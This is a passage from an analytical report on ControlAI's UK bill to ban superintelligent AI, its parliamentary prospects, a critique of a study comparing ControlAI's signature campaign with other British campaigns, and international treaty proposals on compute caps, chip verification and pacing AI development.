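ControlAI published its draft of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 7 September 2026, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported. Sobel introduced the bill in the Commons the next day. It is the clearest case of ControlAI shaping a legislative proposal, because ControlAI wrote the text.

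The bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence in the United Kingdom, punishable by large fines or prison. It would also provide for monitoring and restricting work that could lead to superintelligence, and require the government to seek an international agreement on a global ban. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible.

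The bill's test is whether a system could defeat the authorities, so unlike the definition in ControlAI's policy brief, it doesn't depend on measuring general intelligence. But nobody can safely test for this ability by letting a system try, and a prosecutor would have to show that an unfinished system was going to have it. In practice, enforcement would have to rely mostly on the rules on precursors.

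A British ban would also leave companies free to build superintelligence elsewhere. Sobel admitted in July that his bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own, though he thought it would force the government to face the issue. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September their own plan for a ban, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but that doesn't show that it shaped the Sanders and Casar plan.

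On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that ControlAI published. They asked him to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026). The letter is stronger evidence of support for a ban than the earlier statement, because its signatories explicitly asked for one. But it had fewer signatories than the statement, which 93 MPs and peers had signed by May.

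The government refused to back the bill, saying it was not the right approach, but said it was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI when MPs questioned him that month, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The phrase is close to ControlAI's language, but it also covers cyberattacks and other dangers unrelated to superintelligence. On 23 September, Miotti (2026) argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act before another "warning shot".

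The refusal matters because few bills become law without government support. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for Friday 13 November. Ten Minute Rule bills wait behind those that won a place in an annual ballot, and one MP's objection can block a bill that hasn't been debated. Even after a successful second reading, the bill would still need to pass its remaining Commons stages and then the Lords. Backbenchers often introduce such bills mainly to draw attention to an issue.

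### The comparison with eight other campaigns

The study co-written by lgonza appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money. It compares ControlAI's results up to 5 May 2026 with those of eight other British campaigns. For each, it records how many politicians signed up, how long this took, how many staff the campaign had, and how familiar the issue was at the start. It concludes that ControlAI recruited politicians at or near the fastest rate in the group, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign.

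ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts, and few politicians had heard of superintelligence. By contrast, the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, had experienced political organisers, a sympathetic press and 61% public support before it launched. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, started after Parliament had adopted a net zero target.

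Dividing signatures by time gives a less striking picture, at least for the campaigns that sought support from national lawmakers on a specific demand.

| Campaign | Signatories | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |
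| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 |

Of ControlAI's 125 supporters, 32 are members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The other 93 are at Westminster, and only about half of them are MPs. ControlAI recruited roughly 35 MPs a year, compared with 87 for the People's Pledge.

A similar problem affects the study's comparison with a Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge, which 1,152 local councillors signed in two months. In the study, ControlAI has the support of 8.9% of its target group, compared with 6.8% for the pledge. But ControlAI's 125 supporters are 8.9% of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two Westminster houses, so the calculation seems to include supporters from the devolved legislatures but leave those legislatures out of the total. Using only the 93 Westminster supporters gives 6.6%.

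The choice of campaigns also limits the result. The authors picked eight well-known, fairly successful campaigns that used very different methods, from door-knocking to building networks of MPs. They rated the difficulty of each request themselves, giving ControlAI's a "high" and the Big Ask's a "moderate-high". Those ratings are debatable, since ControlAI's statement asked a government to keep its own promise. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI supplied data and commented on a draft. They disclosed this and invited criticism. Still, their conclusion that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to prevent extinction from AI goes well beyond what a comparison of signatures can show.

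That conclusion needs evidence that signatures lead to policy. Signing doesn't commit a backbencher to vote for a particular bill, and a briefing shows only that someone listened. Ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable, and the study found that the AI industry and its allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with them about AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. This isn't a like-for-like comparison, as noted in the study, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and such meetings are a normal part of a minister's job.

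The Big Ask was a campaign whose signatures did turn into law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined the coalition, and 412 MPs signed a motion, which is fairly easy to do. The government announced a climate change bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law two years later. Climate change was already a familiar issue, so ControlAI had further to go. But 21 months into ControlAI's campaign, the government said no to a bill that had already been written and that more than 70 lawmakers were asking for.

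## Compute limits and an international body in proposals of 2025 and 2026

The 2023 letter called for a global limit on training compute, and for international institutions to enforce it and do joint safety research. While ControlAI was lobbying national parliaments in 2025 and 2026, several groups wrote new proposals for an international agreement. Most kept the compute limit and the inspectors, but few kept the joint laboratory that Bilge and Miotti had both wanted. Only one group both cites Bilge's draft treaty and thanks him for his advice.

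### A treaty run by safety institutes

Scholefield and colleagues ended their March 2025 review by proposing their own treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only if the models and the companies passed a series of audits. Ideally, the rules would cover military as well as civilian models. The treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China took part.

The three don't give a figure for the threshold and would let national AI safety institutes choose and revise it. The earlier proposals they reviewed started anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

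A network of these institutes would replace TAISC's commission. Their staff would examine a model's inner workings at intervals during training, and if the risk seemed unacceptable, the member state would have to make the developer pause. One weakness is that an institute may be able to examine only its own country's models this closely. The others would have to accept its results, which is a lot to ask of the United States and China. China also has no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together do similar work.

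Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible way to check that states comply, followed by remote sensing (such as satellite images of data centres), then inspections, then tracking devices built into chips. They suggest that an international institution could carry out the inspections, so that rival states would be less suspicious of each other.

Their proposed treaty does not include a joint laboratory. They treat joint research as one possible incentive for states to sign, but think trade and a share of AI's benefits are more promising.

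They cite TAISC for its thresholds and laboratory, and *A Narrow Path* on alternatives to measuring compute. They also thank Bilge for his insights, though Barten (2025) notes in *New AI safety treaty paper out* that the people they thank don't necessarily share the paper's views. This is the best-documented link between Bilge and a later treaty proposal, but it leaves out his fixed figures and laboratory.

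### Limits on running AI as well as training it

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed much higher limits in 2025. The technical appendixes to his essay *Keep the Future Human* give an example with a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, which is 40 times TAISC's upper limit. The example also limits running a model to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips. This second limit matters because a finished model can get more done with more computing power.

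Aguirre also counts compute more strictly. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation, which gives the small model some of the larger one's abilities with little additional compute. Aguirre includes the compute that went into the larger model in the small model's total, so a company couldn't train a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, distil it into one that took 10^24, and present the small model as legal.

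In Aguirre's example, the United States acts first. It tells companies to stop any training run above the cap and warns other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't do the same. It then negotiates with China and other countries that make advanced chips to create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chip clusters faster than 10^18 FLOP per second, or about a thousand H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, and the hardware would report its use directly to the agency. The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could offer something like a proof of safety.

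There is no joint laboratory in this plan either. The appendixes don't cite Bilge, so the link to his work is only a similarity.

### The agreement drafted at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, produced the most detailed text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement's fifteen articles are meant above all to reduce the risk of human extinction, and the first is modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

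Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as in Miotti and Wasil's moratorium. People could keep using existing models above that limit but couldn't retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP. For new training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, give supervised access to its data and use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site before it started.

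Those two countries would also form the first Executive Council, which would govern by consensus and could admit others later. A technical body under the council would track chips, monitor training and define forbidden research. The body's head could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, so either country could prevent a stricter limit from lasting.

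Verification relies mainly on chips. Within 120 days, member states would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Inspectors could measure power use, install cameras and rerun declared jobs to check that the owner had described them honestly. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so people could still use existing AI.

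Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but may find it quite difficult to locate clusters of fewer than 100. The limit of 16 is well below what inspectors could be confident of finding.

The agreement doesn't create a joint laboratory, and it mentions a "globally-monitored AI development project" only among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. In the conference version, Scher and colleagues cite the MAGIC proposal as an example of an approach they reject because nobody, including an international project, knows how to make superintelligence safe. They also cite ControlAI's collection of quotations about AI risk, but they don't cite TAISC or *A Narrow Path* or name Bilge in their acknowledgements. Here too, the evidence supports only a claim of similarity.

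### ControlAI's agreement for middle powers, and a bill in Congress

ControlAI's own agreement text, by Alex Amadori and colleagues, covers what other countries could do if the United States and China refused to start. Its summary, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, proposes a coalition that would begin to act once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. These conditions are much harder to meet than the two ratifications required by Miotti and Wasil's treaty.

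Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the coalition and stop importing AI services from them. If an outside country crossed agreed red lines in its AI research, all members would jointly impose the same penalties, escalating to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. For limits and verification, Amadori and colleagues point to a framework like MIRI's articles on training, chips and research. Their summary mentions neither a joint laboratory nor TAISC, so apart from the shared employer, the proposal's only link to Bilge is again a similarity.

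The plan gives middle powers a way to begin, but the United States could put pressure on members one at a time and reward the first to leave. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the coalition together but would also discourage countries from joining. Amadori and colleagues concede that even total isolation may not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach. Members would then have only the self-defence clause left, and using it against a nuclear power could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to prevent.

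In June, Miotti (2026) argued for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an article for general readers. He said inspectors could enforce the ban because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, and because satellites can see large data centres. He didn't give a compute threshold or mention a laboratory. This differs from his proposals of 2023 and 2024, but a short article is weak evidence that ControlAI has abandoned GUARD.

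The American bill has less international content. Sanders and Casar's bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere, according to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The summary doesn't include a compute threshold, an international body or a joint laboratory. In the US, a new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban, and advanced AI development would pause until the agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that merely matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the bill would ban much of what other proposals call AGI.

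| Proposal | Compute limit | International body | Joint laboratory | Link to Bilge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | Safety institutes choose | Network of safety institutes | No | Cited and acknowledged |
| Aguirre's limits | 10^27 FLOP for training, 10^20 per second for running | Agency like the atomic energy agency | No | Similar only |
| MIRI agreement | 10^24 FLOP, with approval needed from 10^22 | US–China council and technical body | Possible condition for ending the halt | Similar only |
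| Middle-power agreement | Left to a text like MIRI's | Coalition of states | No | Similar only; same organisation |
| Sanders and Casar bill | None | None | No | Similar only |

### How quickly a cap loses its effect

Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a cap below the amount of compute in common use would not pause progress, because algorithms and training data would keep improving.

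Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that rate stays constant, the compute needed for a given level of ability will fall by a factor of 6^3, or 216, in three years. A model that takes 10^23 FLOP today would then take about 4.6 × 10^20, so TAISC's lower threshold would have to fall 216-fold to keep companies from building models with the same abilities.

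The same calculation poses a problem for the MIRI agreement. Without other measures, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in about 2.6 years. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. Anyone with half a million dollars could then legally build a model as capable as one trained at the ban's threshold today, without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold progress a year, at which this would take a little over four years.

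The 216-fold figure shows the size of the problem but isn't a forecast, because the rate of progress won't be constant. Scher and colleagues use an earlier estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. AI systems that do AI research could speed progress up, while a treaty that stopped large experiments would probably slow it down.

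### What could replace or support a fixed cap

The simplest reply is to keep lowering the cap, which Aguirre would allow, as would Scher and colleagues. This works only until the cap reaches ordinary equipment. Sixteen H100s could perform 4.6 × 10^20 operations in about eight hours, and further reductions would eventually cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

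Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across hidden sites, and more efficient AI chips. A technical division would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Scientists could still develop AI for purposes like medical diagnosis or climate modelling. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

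This reply deals with the cause of the problem, but it has serious drawbacks. Members couldn't publish or teach banned research, and a new idea is much easier to hide than a data centre. Counting skilled people is also less useful when AI does some of the work. By June 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its models wrote most of its new code, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A small group with access to such models might do research that once took a large team.

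Chip tracking would limit how many people could use improved algorithms, though it wouldn't stop algorithms from improving. If a country left the agreement, tracking would also help because other states would know where that country's computing power was.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate what models can do, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Tests during training, as in Scholefield and colleagues' treaty, partly solve that problem, but they can mislead. As the researcher Luca Righetti has pointed out, a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer biology questions, for instance, may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Aguirre combines the approaches, with stricter safety requirements for AI that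 is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and a compute cap above them. Since a fixed cap weakens so quickly, that combination looks more sensible than relying on compute alone.

Most of these drafts include little on how a cap could be raised. Finke looked at past arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed period of restrictions, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. A state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a data centre for leading models. Finke cites Miotti and Wasil's treaty and Scholefield and colleagues' proposal among those he builds on.

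### Pacing without a ban

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". As Nolan reported, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause.

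Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it. The companies want someone neutral to verify that everyone is slowing down together. A particular worry is AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand them. The statement came out soon after the Hugging Face break-in.

Pacing is meant to let society keep the benefits of better AI and slow down only where the danger is greatest. Scher and colleagues accept that their own agreement would mean giving up useful technology, ending the United States' lead and hurting the industry. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist.

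They argue against waiting because nobody can reliably tell whether the next model will be dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control every copy and what people do with it, which takes much more intrusive monitoring than preventing the training. More chips will also have spread by then. Miotti similarly warns that within a few years building superintelligence could take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible.

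The two sides disagree mainly about whether there will be enough warning. The evidence on testing favours supporters of a ban, because pacing depends on knowing when to slow down and tests can't yet certify a model as safe. But a ban that no major power will sign provides no protection, and pacing at least has support inside the companies that would have to comply.

In practice, the two approaches need many of the same tools. Scher and colleagues would introduce their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust between countries. Pacing also soon becomes an international problem. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a total delay longer than that would cost the United States its lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down. A lasting slowdown would need China's agreement and a way to check that both countries complied.
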